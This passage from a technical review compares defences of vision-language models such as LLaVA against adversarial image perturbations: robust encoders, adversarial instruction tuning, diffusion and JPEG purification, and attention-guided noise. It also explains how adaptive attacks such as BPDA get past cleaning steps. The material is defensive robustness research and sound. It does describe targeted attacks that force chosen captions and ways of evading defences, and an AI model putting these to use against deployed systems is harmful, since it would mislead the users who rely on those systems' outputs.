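plus a mirror-image term for matching each caption to its image. Wang and colleagues trained the text encoder beforehand on clean data and then froze it. Half of the captions came from the web and half from a language model that had redescribed the images. They also added a loss for writing captions, because it improved both clean and attacked results in early experiments.

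To save computation, they showed the encoder small images for most of the training. Halving an image's width and height leaves a quarter as many patches to process.

| Phase | Image width | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed, with repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 pixels | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 2 | 224 pixels | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 3 | 336 pixels | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

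The training used more than 2,000 times as many images in total as FARE's two passes over ImageNet. It took about a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU processors.

ΔCLIP classified 60.0% of ImageNet pictures correctly at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA⁴ and 35.4% for FARE⁴. The gap was widest on photographs of car models, where ΔCLIP reached 88.0% and FARE⁴ 12.7%. Wang and colleagues suspect that TeCoA and FARE overfit to ImageNet. But web data didn't help on satellite images, where ΔCLIP scored 5.0% under attack, less than FARE⁴'s 11.1%.

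They then built two kinds of multimodal model on ΔCLIP. ΔLLaVA was trained with LLaVA's normal procedure, while Δ²LLaVA was trained with adversarial instruction tuning, using either three PGD steps at a budget of 4/255 or five at 8/255. The second superscript gives this budget. The table shows CIDEr scores for COCO and accuracy for VQAv2 under the ensemble attack.

| Model | COCO, clean | COCO, 4/255 | COCO, 8/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 | VQAv2, 8/255 |
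|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| LLaVA, FARE⁴ | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4% | 30.5% | 20.7% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8% | 59.6% | 41.1% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁴ | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 73.8% | 64.9% | 43.9% |
| Δ²LLaVA⁸ | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5% | 61.0% | 52.4% |

ΔLLaVA nearly doubles FARE⁴'s caption score at 4/255 and loses almost nothing on clean photographs. The clean comparison slightly favours ΔLLaVA, because ΔCLIP takes images 336 pixels wide and the CLIP encoder in the table takes them at 224. In a separate test with CLIP at 336 pixels, the original LLaVA scored slightly higher on VQAv2, with 76.6% against 75.9%. ΔCLIP is also about twice the size of FARE's encoder, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

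Adversarial instruction tuning adds less, and its benefit depends on the perturbation budget. Tuning at 8/255 raises VQAv2 accuracy at that budget by 11.3 points but lowers the clean COCO score by 11.5 points. The tuned model also scores below ΔLLaVA on captions at 4/255.

Tuning made a larger difference against the targeted attacks at 16/255. These had succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE⁴ and succeeded 55.0% of the time against ΔLLaVA, so a robust encoder alone was little better at this budget. Tuning lowered the rate to 20.0% for Δ²LLaVA⁴ and 3.3% for Δ²LLaVA⁸. Some of the attack images for the Δ²LLaVA models contained visible fragments of the target sentence, which suggests that meaningless pixel patterns no longer worked well and that a person would be more likely to notice the attack.

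### Eight encoders in the same model

Malik and colleagues put existing encoders into LLaVA-1.5 with Vicuna-7B rather than training new ones. The strongest come from AdvXL. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced AdvXL in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* to test whether adversarial training improves with scale as ordinary training does. They first train on small web images with weak attacks, using a frozen CLIP text encoder to turn captions into targets. They then train for a shorter period on ImageNet, with larger images and stronger attacks.

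In a trial with a small network, shrinking the images for the first training phase cut its computation by 75% and lowered accuracy under attack by only 2.0 points, but leaving out the second phase lowered that accuracy by another 13.2 points. The weights in the project's code repository, UCSC-VLAA's *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), were trained on 5.12 billion images at 84 pixels, then on 44.8 million larger ones, the equivalent of 35 passes over ImageNet. AdvXL-G, the largest encoder, classifies 71.0% of ImageNet images correctly under AutoAttack at 4/255, almost nine points above the best entry in Bunzel's leaderboard data.

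The AdvXLCLIP encoders went through only the web phase. ViT-B/16 is a small classifier trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. For a fair comparison, Malik and colleagues retrained FARE⁴ for images 336 pixels wide. The table shows average CIDEr scores on COCO and Flickr30k and average accuracy on four question sets, with 500 images per dataset. The attacked columns show results under the ensemble attack at 8/255.

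| Encoder | Parameters | Adversarial training data | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Answers, clean | Answers, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 304 million | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| ViT-B/16 | about 86 million | ImageNet with labels | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| FARE⁴ | 304 million | ImageNet without labels | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| AdvXL-H | 632 million | Web images with captions, then ImageNet with labels | 82.9 | 32.9 | 44.6% | 21.3% |
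| AdvXL-G | 1 billion | Same as AdvXL-H | 85.7 | 34.4 | 45.8% | 22.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 304 million | Web images with captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |

Sim-CLIP⁴ scored slightly below FARE⁴, with 11.2 for captions and 13.1% for answers. AdPO again did better than FARE, as Liu and colleagues had reported, but was still far behind the web-trained encoders under the ensemble attack. AdvXLCLIP-H, the larger version of AdvXLCLIP-L, averaged 44.2 for captions.

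The pattern held on all the datasets except VizWiz, where FARE⁴ scored 23.9% under attack and AdvXLCLIP-L 23.0%. VizWiz also gives credit for the reply "unanswerable", so this exception may mean little.

AdvXLCLIP-L is the best evidence for Malik and colleagues' argument that compatibility with ordinary CLIP limits an encoder's robustness. It has the same architecture and size as FARE's encoder, but its caption score under attack is three times as high. However, it was also trained on far more images. Nobody has tried FARE's loss on a billion images, so FARE's low scores could be due to its short training as much as to the compatibility requirement.

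*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, tested whether LLaVA could combine the benefits of two encoders. With AdvXL-G alone, LLaVA scored 93.2 on COCO under a single APGD attack at 4/255. Adding ordinary CLIP raised the clean score from 110.4 to 125.9 but lowered the score under attack to 18.1. The attacker can disrupt the text through the weaker encoder, and the decoder cannot distinguish the reliable features from the corrupted ones.

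Resistance to attacks didn't imply resistance to bad weather or poor lighting. Going from light to heavy fog lowered the caption score by 14% with ordinary CLIP, 57% with AdvXL-G and 84% with FARE⁴. Severe loss of contrast lowered the score by about 95% with both robust encoders and by 31% with CLIP. This weakness could matter more than attacks for an outdoor camera, which may never be attacked.

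### Predicting which encoders will work

Training LLaVA around every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik and colleagues propose a cheaper test. They freeze the robust encoder φ_r and train only a matrix W that converts its features into those of ordinary CLIP, φ_c, for the same clean images:

$$L_{\text{align}}(W) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1 - \cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\, W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

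where B is the number of images in the batch. They then use Wφ_r as a CLIP classifier and attack it with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. If a simple linear conversion gives accurate labels even under attack, the robust features must contain much of what CLIP's do, in a form that is easy to extract. LLaVA's projector has a similar job, so it should be able to convert them for the decoder.

AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on this test, while encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet did much worse. In *Robust-LLaVA*'s version of the test, the small ImageNet-only encoders scored below 60% on every dataset, and the AdvXL encoders scored between 40% and 85%, depending on the dataset.

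The alignment test correctly predicted that, of the three of these encoders used in LLaVA, both AdvXL models would give better captions under attack than ViT-B/16, and the difference was large. But three cases are weak support for a predictive test, and accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures would also have ranked AdvXL above ViT-B/16. AdvXLCLIP-L would make a better trial because it gives better captions than AdvXL-G but might well have lower ImageNet accuracy, since it had no ImageNet phase. If the alignment test ranked it above AdvXL-G, developers would have a reason to use the test instead of an ordinary classification score. The published comparison covers the AdvXL models and ImageNet-only encoders but not AdvXLCLIP.

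### Do captions matter more than scale?

Malik and colleagues conclude from the encoder comparison that adversarial training on images with text is "the critical factor" and that scale without text isn't enough. Their evidence for the second claim is ViT-B/16, which scored only 7.3. However, ViT-B/16 differs from AdvXLCLIP-L in at least three ways. It learned from labels instead of captions, it has less than a third as many parameters, and it trained on about 1.3 million different images instead of more than a billion. Any of these differences could explain the low score. Because ViT-B/16 is small and trained on little data, we can't infer from its score how well a large model trained on many images without text would do.

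AdvXLCLIP-L scores 7.2 points higher than AdvXL-G with less than a third of its parameters, so a larger network isn't the main source of robustness. AdvXL-H is the same size as AdvXLCLIP-H and differs mainly in its extra training phase on ImageNet labels, but it scores 11.3 points lower for captions under attack. On clean TextVQA questions, which require reading text in images, its accuracy is 21.0%, compared with 42.3% for AdvXLCLIP-H. Training on object labels evidently removes details that the decoder needs, as it did with TeCoA.

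This supports the claim that labels do harm at the end of training. It doesn't separate the effect of captions from the effect of more data, because every encoder that did well was trained with captions and on a large dataset. To separate them, someone would have to train two encoders of the same size on the same billion images with the same attacks, one with captions and one with labels or no text, and put both into LLaVA. A third encoder, trained with captions on only a million images, would show how much captions help without a large dataset.

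A cheaper experiment could use ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 13 million labelled images in 19,000 classes, which the AdvXL project also used for adversarial training. A large encoder trained only on it would at least remove the difference in network size. In the alignment test, ConvNeXt-L, an ImageNet-only encoder more than twice the size of ViT-B/16, also fell well short of the AdvXL models. That is a hint of the likely result, but Malik and colleagues didn't put ConvNeXt-L into LLaVA.

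Small-scale experiments disagree about whether adding captions to the training helps. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds captions to FARE's loss, so that the encoder must also match each attacked image to its own description and separate it from the most similar other caption in the batch. At 2/255, the paper reports better captions and answers from LLaVA with this encoder than with FARE or TeCoA. In one example, LLaVA described an attacked photograph of a crane as a giraffe with both older encoders and as a crane with the new one. But Waseda and colleagues tried a very similar combination in QT-AFT and found it no better than FARE inside LLaVA. Any benefit from captions at this scale is small compared with the gap between FARE⁴ and AdvXLCLIP-L.

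### What adversarial instruction tuning adds

Malik and colleagues then applied adversarial instruction tuning to the model with AdvXLCLIP-L, using three PGD steps at 4/255 and keeping the encoder frozen. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, the average caption score rose from 41.6 to 43.5 and average question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the caption score fell from 96.1 to 92.1 and accuracy from 51.9% to 49.4%.

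The next table shows these gains alongside those in *Double Visual Defense*, all at 8/255. The two groups used different image samples and encoders, so only comparisons within a column are fair.

| Model | COCO, Wang and colleagues | COCO, Malik and colleagues | VQAv2, Wang and colleagues | VQAv2, Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with FARE⁴ | 30.4 | 17.9 | 20.7% | 19.1% |
| LLaVA with a web-trained robust encoder | 76.4 | 53.1 | 41.1% | 37.6% |
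| The same, with adversarial instruction tuning | 81.3 | 56.2 | 52.4% | 42.8% |

In both studies, the encoder accounts for about nine-tenths of the total improvement over FARE⁴ on captions. On VQAv2, it accounts for about two-thirds in one study and just over three-quarters in the other. Tuning may help more with questions because a short answer depends on one or two tokens, which the training attacks target directly, while a caption can go wrong in many places.

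Stronger attacks during training didn't help further. The caption average was 42.1 with one PGD step, 43.5 with three and 42.7 with five. These differences are small enough that they may be partly due to chance, as may the 1.9-point gain from tuning itself. Attacking the images in the first stage as well gave 42.0 for captions and 30.7% for questions, and Malik and colleagues judged that these results didn't justify the extra computation.

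Tuning did improve one result on clean images, raising the F1 score on POPE from 83.4 to 84.8. POPE tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. FARE⁴ scored 77.1 on it, and ordinary CLIP scored 86.4.

### Why the training fails on ordinary CLIP

Both groups also tried adversarial instruction tuning on LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder. Wang and colleagues report only that the model "completely crashed". In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the average caption score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to 36.5%. Under the ensemble attack at 8/255, the model scored 1.3 on COCO and 0.4 on Flickr30k, no better than before the training. Attacking the images in both training stages raised the clean caption score slightly, to 60.8, but the model still had no robustness.

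Malik and colleagues attribute the failure to fragile visual features, but keeping the CLIP encoder frozen made that failure almost unavoidable. If a change of 4/255 can make the features of a boat look like those of a bus, no adjustment to the projector or decoder can recover the boat. The decoder is then trained to write "boat" when its input indicates a bus, and the easiest way to reduce the loss is to rely less on the picture and more on likely wording, which also makes the model worse on clean photographs.

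The decoder still used the picture. Its clean COCO score was 77.4, while captions shuffled between photographs score about 3. Its accuracy on VQAv2 under the ensemble attack was only 1.1%, so it hadn't learned to fall back on safe guesses, which would have got some yes-or-no questions right even under attack. It probably kept relying on the picture because it was trained against three PGD steps, a much weaker attack than the ensemble. The training images would then have kept some usable information, and the decoder would have learned to depend on features that a stronger attacker could still control.

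The crash in *Double Visual Defense* needs a different explanation if Wang and colleagues followed their usual recipe, which lets the encoder change. The encoder could in principle have become robust during tuning, but its learning rate was one-twentieth of the normal rate and the run was short compared with its pre-training. The decoder may therefore have deteriorated long before the encoder improved.

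Malik and colleagues call robust visual features "a strict prerequisite" for adversarial training of a multimodal model. Their experiment supports this for a frozen encoder, where training the decoder failed. It doesn't rule out starting from ordinary CLIP and making the encoder robust through the text loss. AdPO, which updates only the encoder, does something close to this with some success. To test whether tuning really requires prior training on billions of adversarial images, an experiment could first tune the encoder through LLaVA's decoder at a normal learning rate and only then adjust the decoder.

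### Should tuning change a robust encoder?

Wang and colleagues used a robust encoder, ΔCLIP, and kept updating it slowly during adversarial instruction tuning. Malik and colleagues froze their robust encoder, AdvXLCLIP-L, but also tested updating it. Updating the encoder lowered the average caption score under the ensemble attack from 43.5 to 35.1, below the 41.6 the model scored without any adversarial tuning. With attacks in both stages, updating the encoder lowered the score from 42.0 to about 36.7. Clean scores rose slightly.

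Updating the encoder lowered the score less under weaker attacks. Under a single APGD run, the frozen encoder gave 81.2 and the updated one 79.4 at 4/255, compared with 65.3 and 59.3 at 8/255. The encoder had become robust through training on billions of attacked images, and a short run on instruction data with three-step attacks may have overwritten part of that robustness. If so, the updated model would still withstand attacks like those in its training but not stronger ones.

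Δ²LLaVA nevertheless became more robust while training updated its encoder, ΔCLIP. Its low learning rate may have limited the damage from these updates, and the Δ²LLaVA⁸ version also trained against stronger attacks, with five steps at 8/255. But Wang and colleagues report no version with a frozen encoder, so the model might have done better without the updates.

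## Experiments that clean the image before the model reads it

A defender who can't retrain a model can still clean each image before the model reads it. Except where noted, the scores below are for defence-unaware attacks, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on the undefended model and the tester then passes the attacked image through the defence. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can adapt the attack to it, so these scores are a best case for the defences.

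Most of the evidence comes from Fu and colleagues, who compared DiffCAP with three other methods. JPEG-DL is JPEG compression with trainable settings. DiffPure adds a fixed amount of noise and removes it with a diffusion model. CLIPure corrects CLIP's pooled vector and leaves the pixels unchanged. Fu and colleagues ran an ensemble attack on LLaVA, using 500 images per task. They also attacked a small CLIP classifier on 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The table gives accuracy for ImageNet-R and the two question sets, and CIDEr scores for COCO, under attacks at 4/255.

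| Defence | ImageNet-R, clean | ImageNet-R, attacked | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, attacked | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 0% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0% | 74.5% | 0% |
| JPEG-DL | 87.8% | 16.4% | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% | 68.8% | 45.8% |
| DiffPure | 81.0% | 79.7% | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
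| CLIPure | 87.7% | 84.6% | 115.1 | 3.4 | 36.1% | 1.4% | 73.3% | 2.1% |
| DiffCAP | 87.2% | 81.1% | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% | 70.3% | 68.5% |

CLIPure protects the classifier best but the captions worst. JPEG-DL protects the classifier least but restores two-thirds of LLaVA's caption score. The JPEG-DL result is hard to interpret because the classifier and caption tests use different attacks and encoders, but the CLIPure result has a fairly clear cause.

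### Why CLIPure protects labels and not captions

CLIPure starts from the idea that an attack pushes an image's vector away from the region where the vectors of ordinary photographs lie. To push it back, Zhang and colleagues use the text vector $\bar{w}$ of an unfinished sentence, "a photo of a.", with no class name. The method has four steps:

1. Compute the image's pooled vector and scale it to length 1, giving u.
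2. Find the direction in which u should move to become more similar to the unfinished sentence.
3. Take a small step of size η in that direction, and repeat.
4. Compare the corrected vector with the class names as usual.

In symbols, each step is

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta\,\nabla_u \cos(u, \bar{w})$$

On 512 ImageNet images, similarity to the unfinished sentence separated clean from attacked images far better than a diffusion model's estimate of how likely the pixels were. When Zhang and colleagues skipped the scaling in step 1 and moved the vectors at their original lengths, they struggled to get accuracy on attacked ImageNet images above 10%. A second version of CLIPure worked slightly less well. It keeps the unfinished sentence but uses a generative model of CLIP vectors, instead of cosine similarity, to measure how ordinary a vector is.

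CLIPure barely helped LLaVA, which under attack scored 3.4 on COCO with CLIPure and 3.1 with no defence. Fu and colleagues suggest that CLIPure probably repairs a vector the decoder doesn't rely on, but they didn't test this.

LLaVA's design supports the explanation. CLIP's encoder processes one vector per patch and one extra summary vector, and the pooled vector comes from the summary vector after the last layer. LLaVA-1.5 discards the summary vector and takes its patch vectors from the layer before the last. CLIPure corrects the pooled vector after the encoder has already computed the patch vectors that the decoder receives, so the correction can't affect the text.

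Like CLIPure, FARE targets only the pooled vector, but CLIPure changes that vector directly, while FARE changes the encoder's weights, which also affect the patch vectors.

The difference in encoders is an unlikely alternative explanation. LLaVA's encoder is more than three times the size of the CLIP model on which Fu and colleagues measured the 84.6%, which has 88 million parameters, and Zhang and colleagues found that CLIPure generally works better on larger CLIP models.

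The OpenFlamingo results fit this explanation less well. CLIPure raised the model's VQAv2 accuracy at 4/255 from 0% to 17.5% and its COCO score from 1.1 to 5.3. If the correction never reached the decoder, the answers shouldn't have changed. Perhaps the version Fu and colleagues attached to OpenFlamingo altered more than the pooled vector, or perhaps some of the attacked answers were so unstable that small numerical differences changed them. A direct test would be to give the decoder the patch vectors from a clean image and the pooled vector from its attacked copy, then do the reverse, and check which combination damages the answers.

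Extending CLIPure to the patch vectors wouldn't be simple. CLIP's training aligns only the pooled vector with text, so the text "a photo of a." gives no obvious target for a patch that shows a strip of sky.

### Compression

JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and describes each one as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad shading to fine texture. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for fine texture, because people hardly notice the loss. The rounding can also remove a perturbation. If strengths are rounded to the nearest ten, 21 and 24 both become 20, so a change of 3 disappears. But a change of 8 turns 21 into 29, which rounds to 30, so the change grows from 8 to 10.

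This makes JPEG less effective against larger attacks. With JPEG-DL, LLaVA scored 106.4 on COCO for perturbations of 2/255, 77.2 for 4/255 and 5.0 for 16/255. Stronger compression would remove larger perturbations, but it would also remove more of the picture.

### DiffPure and DiffCAP

DiffPure held up much better against large perturbations, with a COCO score of 105.0 at 4/255 and 100.0 at 16/255. It adds the same amount of noise to every image, up to diffusion time 0.075, a setting that Nie and colleagues had tuned for classifiers. DiffCAP instead adds noise until the image's features stop changing much:

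1. Compute the suspect image's features with a small CLIP encoder.
2. Add noise, moving the diffusion time forward by 0.01.
3. Compute the features of the noisier image and their cosine similarity to the previous features.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.96, stop adding noise. Otherwise return to step 2.
5. Remove the noise with a pre-trained diffusion model and give the result to the multimodal model.

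The reasoning is that an attacked image's features are unstable, so they change a lot when noise is first added and settle once the noise overwhelms the perturbation. The accompanying theorems don't cover perturbations of this size. A typical image needs only two or three passes through the loop.

To set the threshold, they took 100 pairs of clean and attacked images, added noise to both in steps, and recorded how similar each image's features were from one step to the next. They stopped when a statistical test could no longer distinguish the clean similarities from the attacked ones, and used the average clean similarity as the threshold. This was 0.958, and it varied by only 0.003 when they changed the number of pairs or the random seed. The threshold was 0.95 for colour photographs and 0.97 for black-and-white sketches, and accuracy changed little within this range.

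DiffCAP scored higher than DiffPure on every captioning and question-answering test. In one example, OpenFlamingo described an attacked street photograph as a woman pointing a gun at a group of students. After DiffCAP cleaned the image, OpenFlamingo correctly described a man in a plaid shirt standing in front of a traffic light.

DiffCAP also worked against a targeted attack. Fu and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' method to push MiniGPT-4 towards a chosen caption, using gradients from another model. Responses to clean images had an average similarity of 0.419 to the target caption. The attack raised this to 0.730, and DiffCAP lowered it to 0.465. Under a stronger version of the attack, which also queries MiniGPT-4 itself, the similarity was 0.763 without DiffCAP and 0.435 with it.

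The stopping rule contributes less to DiffCAP's advantage than these results suggest. When Fu and colleagues shortened DiffPure's fixed noise time from 0.075 to 0.020, DiffCAP's lead on COCO at 4/255 fell from 11.9 points to 5.9. So about half of the lead came from using less noise, which a defender can do without measuring any features. DiffPure's usual setting evidently removes too much of the detail needed for captioning.

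For attack budgets above 4/255, Fu and colleagues also added a minimum noise time of 0.04 to the rule to make sure the denoising was sufficient. With that minimum, LLaVA scored 109.7 on COCO at 16/255. But a real defender doesn't know the attacker's budget and would have to apply the minimum to every image, including clean ones.

In the table, DiffCAP raises the caption score for clean photographs from 115.5 to 120.4. This increase is probably due to sampling. The undefended scores are identical to those Schlarmann and colleagues published earlier, so they may come from a different set of 500 images than the DiffCAP scores. When Fu and colleagues captioned the same 100 photographs with and without DiffCAP, the defence lowered LLaVA's clean score from 125.9 to 122.2 and raised OpenFlamingo's from 90.1 to 92.4.

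### The cost for writing in images

Purification harms performance most on questions about text in images. On clean TextVQA pictures, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 37.1% to 20.9% with DiffPure and to 28.3% with DiffCAP. In relative terms, DiffPure reduced LLaVA's accuracy by 44% on these questions and by 10% on the general questions in VQAv2, and it reduced the model's caption score by 8%. OpenFlamingo's TextVQA accuracy also fell, from 23.8% to 13.6% with DiffPure and to 18.6% with DiffCAP.

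The attack causes almost none of this loss, since accuracy with either purifier is about the same on clean and attacked images. Adding noise and then removing it makes the perturbation harmless, but also erases so much of the lettering that the model can't read the sign.

A denoiser's plausible guess is good enough for grass or brickwork but not for letters, and small print may be only a few pixels high. Adding less noise reduces the damage, and DiffCAP's images stay closer to the originals than DiffPure's. In the LLaVA captioning test at 4/255, their mean squared pixel error was a little over a third as large.

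JPEG-DL preserves far more of the text in images, scoring 34.6% on clean TextVQA images. Under attack at 2/255, it scored 27.2%, close to DiffCAP's 29.0% and above DiffPure's 22.0%. Compression could be the better choice for a system that mostly reads documents if only very small perturbations were expected, but it loses that advantage by 4/255.

Cleaning unattacked images with DiffCAP didn't make LLaVA invent objects. The 13-billion-parameter model's F1 score on the POPE hallucination test rose slightly in all three categories, for instance from 84.3 to 85.1 on questions about common objects.

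### Run times

The next table shows what each method adds to the processing of one COCO image in Fu and colleagues' tests, not counting the multimodal model itself.

| Method | Time per image | Peak GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG-DL | 0.01 seconds | None (runs on the CPU) |
| CLIPure | 0.01 seconds | 0.3 GB |
| DiffCAP | 1.1 seconds | 2.5 GB |
| DiffPure | 2.3 seconds | 2.7 GB |

DiffCAP spends nearly all of its time denoising. Each pass through its loop takes about 10 milliseconds, so checking the features takes much less time than it saves.

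The second or two that DiffPure adds matters more when the model's output is short. A model that answers a question in one word may finish in a fraction of a second, so DiffPure makes the total wait many times longer. If the model writes several paragraphs, the same delay is a small part of the wait.

### Why random noise helps

Diffusion purifiers add noise and then remove it. Malik and colleagues tried only the first step, adding Gaussian or uniform noise to each image before LLaVA processed it. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, this raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of models with robust encoders, and performance on clean images hardly changed. The attack they tested against accounted for the added noise by averaging its loss over several noisy copies of the image.

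It isn't obvious why this should work, because random noise doesn't cancel a perturbation. Suppose an encoder were linear, with weights w. For an image x, a perturbation δ and noise n, its output would be

$$w\cdot(x+\delta+n) = w\cdot x + w\cdot\delta + w\cdot n$$

In a linear encoder, the noise term averages out to zero and the attack's contribution, w·δ, remains. Noise can help only because real encoders aren't linear. The attacker has spent hundreds of steps searching for one precise arrangement of pixels that gives a very high loss, and most nearby arrangements are less harmful, so adding random noise almost always weakens the attack. A clean photograph hasn't been optimised in this way, so the same noise changes its features much less.

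Malik and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this account. As they added more noise, the features of attacked images changed much more than those of clean images, and became more similar to those of the clean originals. The cosine similarity between each attacked image's features and those of its clean original rose from 0.53 without noise to 0.71 at the strongest setting, measured on the projector's output, which is what the decoder receives.

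A similarity of 0.71 is still well below 1, so the decoder must tolerate considerable error in its input. The attack had steered the features towards particular wrong words, and noise may only have to disrupt that steering. In the model that Malik and colleagues had trained adversarially from a robust encoder, the similarity was about 0.95 even without noise. Adding noise hardly changed it and gave only a little more protection.

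The experiments also tested changes to the prompt, such as warning the model that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation or adding random text before the question. With ordinary CLIP, these changes made almost no difference under the ensemble attack, because changing the prompt can't restore information that the attack has removed from the features.

### Using the model's attention to choose the noise

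If random noise weakens an attack, carefully chosen noise might do more. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)*, base the choice on the decoder's attention, the set of weights that determines how much each visual token contributes when the decoder writes a word. They found that an attack changes how the first word of the answer attends to the image, and that random noise moves this pattern part of the way back. F3 works as follows:

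1. Add uniform random noise of up to 16/255 to a copy of the suspect image.
2. Run the model on the original and the noisy copy, and record the attention pattern for the first word of each answer.
3. Compute the gradient of the difference between the two patterns with respect to the original's pixels.
4. Move each pixel in the direction that makes the original's pattern more like the noisy copy's, by up to 32/255.

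F3 makes the attacked image look noisier, but the model answers better. InstructBLIP, which passes image features to its decoder through a small transformer, scored 75.95% on clean VQAv2 questions, 24.88% under attack, and 54.74% under attack with F3. F3 also raised LLaVA's score from 17.19% to 54.92% under an attack at 16/255, and a small Qwen2.5-VL model's score from 22.66% to 47.58%.

F3 also lowers accuracy on clean images. At the strongest setting, InstructBLIP's clean score fell by almost 13 points, to 63.26%. On questions about ImageNet pictures, F3 scored 72.8% on clean images and 65.1% under attack, while DiffPure scored 62.3% and 59.9%. F3 made inference about four times slower on a 7-billion-parameter model, while DiffPure made it about 50 times slower. F3 also works at any image size, which helps with models like Qwen2.5-VL that accept varying resolutions.

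Zhang, Xie and colleagues attribute part of F3's success to fine control over how far each pixel moves, but the final version seems to do better than an earlier one mainly because it moves the pixels further. The earlier version chose the size of each change at random between zero and the limit, so the average change was half the limit. In their own tests, it scored 46.15% with a limit of 32/255, and the final version scored 45.39% with a limit of 16/255. The scores are about as close at smaller limits when the earlier version's limit is again twice the final version's.

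The target pattern may also matter less than expected. In a preliminary experiment, Zhang, Xie and colleagues gave the earlier version the clean image's attention pattern, which a real defender wouldn't have. It scored 45.89%, no better than with the noisy copy as the guide. It would be worth testing whether an unrelated attention pattern works equally well.

In these tests, random noise alone of up to 16/255 left InstructBLIP's attacked score at 24.80%, and noise of 32/255 raised it only to 31.34%. This is hard to reconcile with Malik and colleagues' results for LLaVA. The main attack on InstructBLIP penalised large perturbations without strictly limiting them, so many may have been too large for the noise to disrupt. The models also differ in how they connect the encoder to the decoder. Running both attacks on both models would show whether the attack or the model explains the different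 results.

F3's scores shouldn't be compared with DiffCAP's either. The attack on InstructBLIP ran for only 50 steps and left the model with about a third of its clean accuracy, whereas the ensemble attack reduced LLaVA's score to zero.

### Adapting the purifier or the model, and detecting attacks

In the methods above, the diffusion model was not trained on attacked images, and the multimodal model was not trained on purified ones. Two later methods each add one of these kinds of training. CoDefend trains the diffusion model further on pairs of attacked and clean images, so that it learns to reverse adversarial perturbations rather than noise in general, and it also optimises the text prompt. This should preserve more detail, but it loses one of DiffPure's main advantages, which is that it doesn't depend on any particular attack, so a purifier trained on one attack may do worse against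 another.

DiffPure-VLM fine-tunes the multimodal model itself on noisy images so that it tolerates Gaussian noise. The diffusion step then only has to make the adversarial perturbation resemble random noise, not restore a perfect photograph. In principle this allows gentler purification, which could spare some of the lettering that DiffPure destroys. But the method was designed to prevent harmful output, so its success is only weak evidence about how well the model would read signs.

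MirrorCheck tries to detect attacked images instead of repairing them. It uses the multimodal model to caption the image, generates a new image from the caption with an image generator, and compares the new image with the original. If an attack has made the model describe a boat as a bus, the generator produces a bus, and the two images don't match.

The comparison has to use an encoder that the attack doesn't affect. A feature attack on CLIP moves the boat's vector close to a bus's, so CLIP might rate the drawing as a very close match to the original. Even with a good encoder, the method can only detect errors that show up in the drawing. An attack that changes a phone number on a poster, or makes the model write a thousand accurate words about a dog, could go undetected. The system also has to request a caption even when the user has asked something else, and an attack optimised for the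 user's question may leave that caption correct.

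## How results change with what the attacker knows

Most of the high scores for purifiers come from tests with attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. A real attacker may find out about the defence or guess that there is one, and many classifier defences have failed against attacks designed specifically for them, known as adaptive attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, seven of which relied on making gradients useless to the attacker. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes attacks that broke thirteen more, although the developers had already tried to test their defences with adaptive attacks.

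### Two tools for attacking a cleaning step

An attack needs a gradient with respect to the pixels that the attacker controls, and a cleaning step stands between those pixels and the model. Write D for the cleaning step, z = D(x) for the cleaned image and L for the loss. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x L(D(x)) = J_D(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L(z)$$

where J_D(x) is a matrix that describes how each pixel of the cleaned image responds to each pixel of the input. JPEG compression rounds numbers, so a tiny change to the input usually changes nothing in the output, and the matrix is almost entirely zero. An attacker who uses it gets no direction to follow, although larger changes still get through.

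Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real cleaning step on the forward pass and substitutes a simpler function when computing gradients on the backward pass. The simplest substitute is the identity, which assumes that any change to the input changes the cleaned image by the same amount. This works well when most small changes survive the cleaning, but less well for a diffusion purifier, which is designed to remove them.

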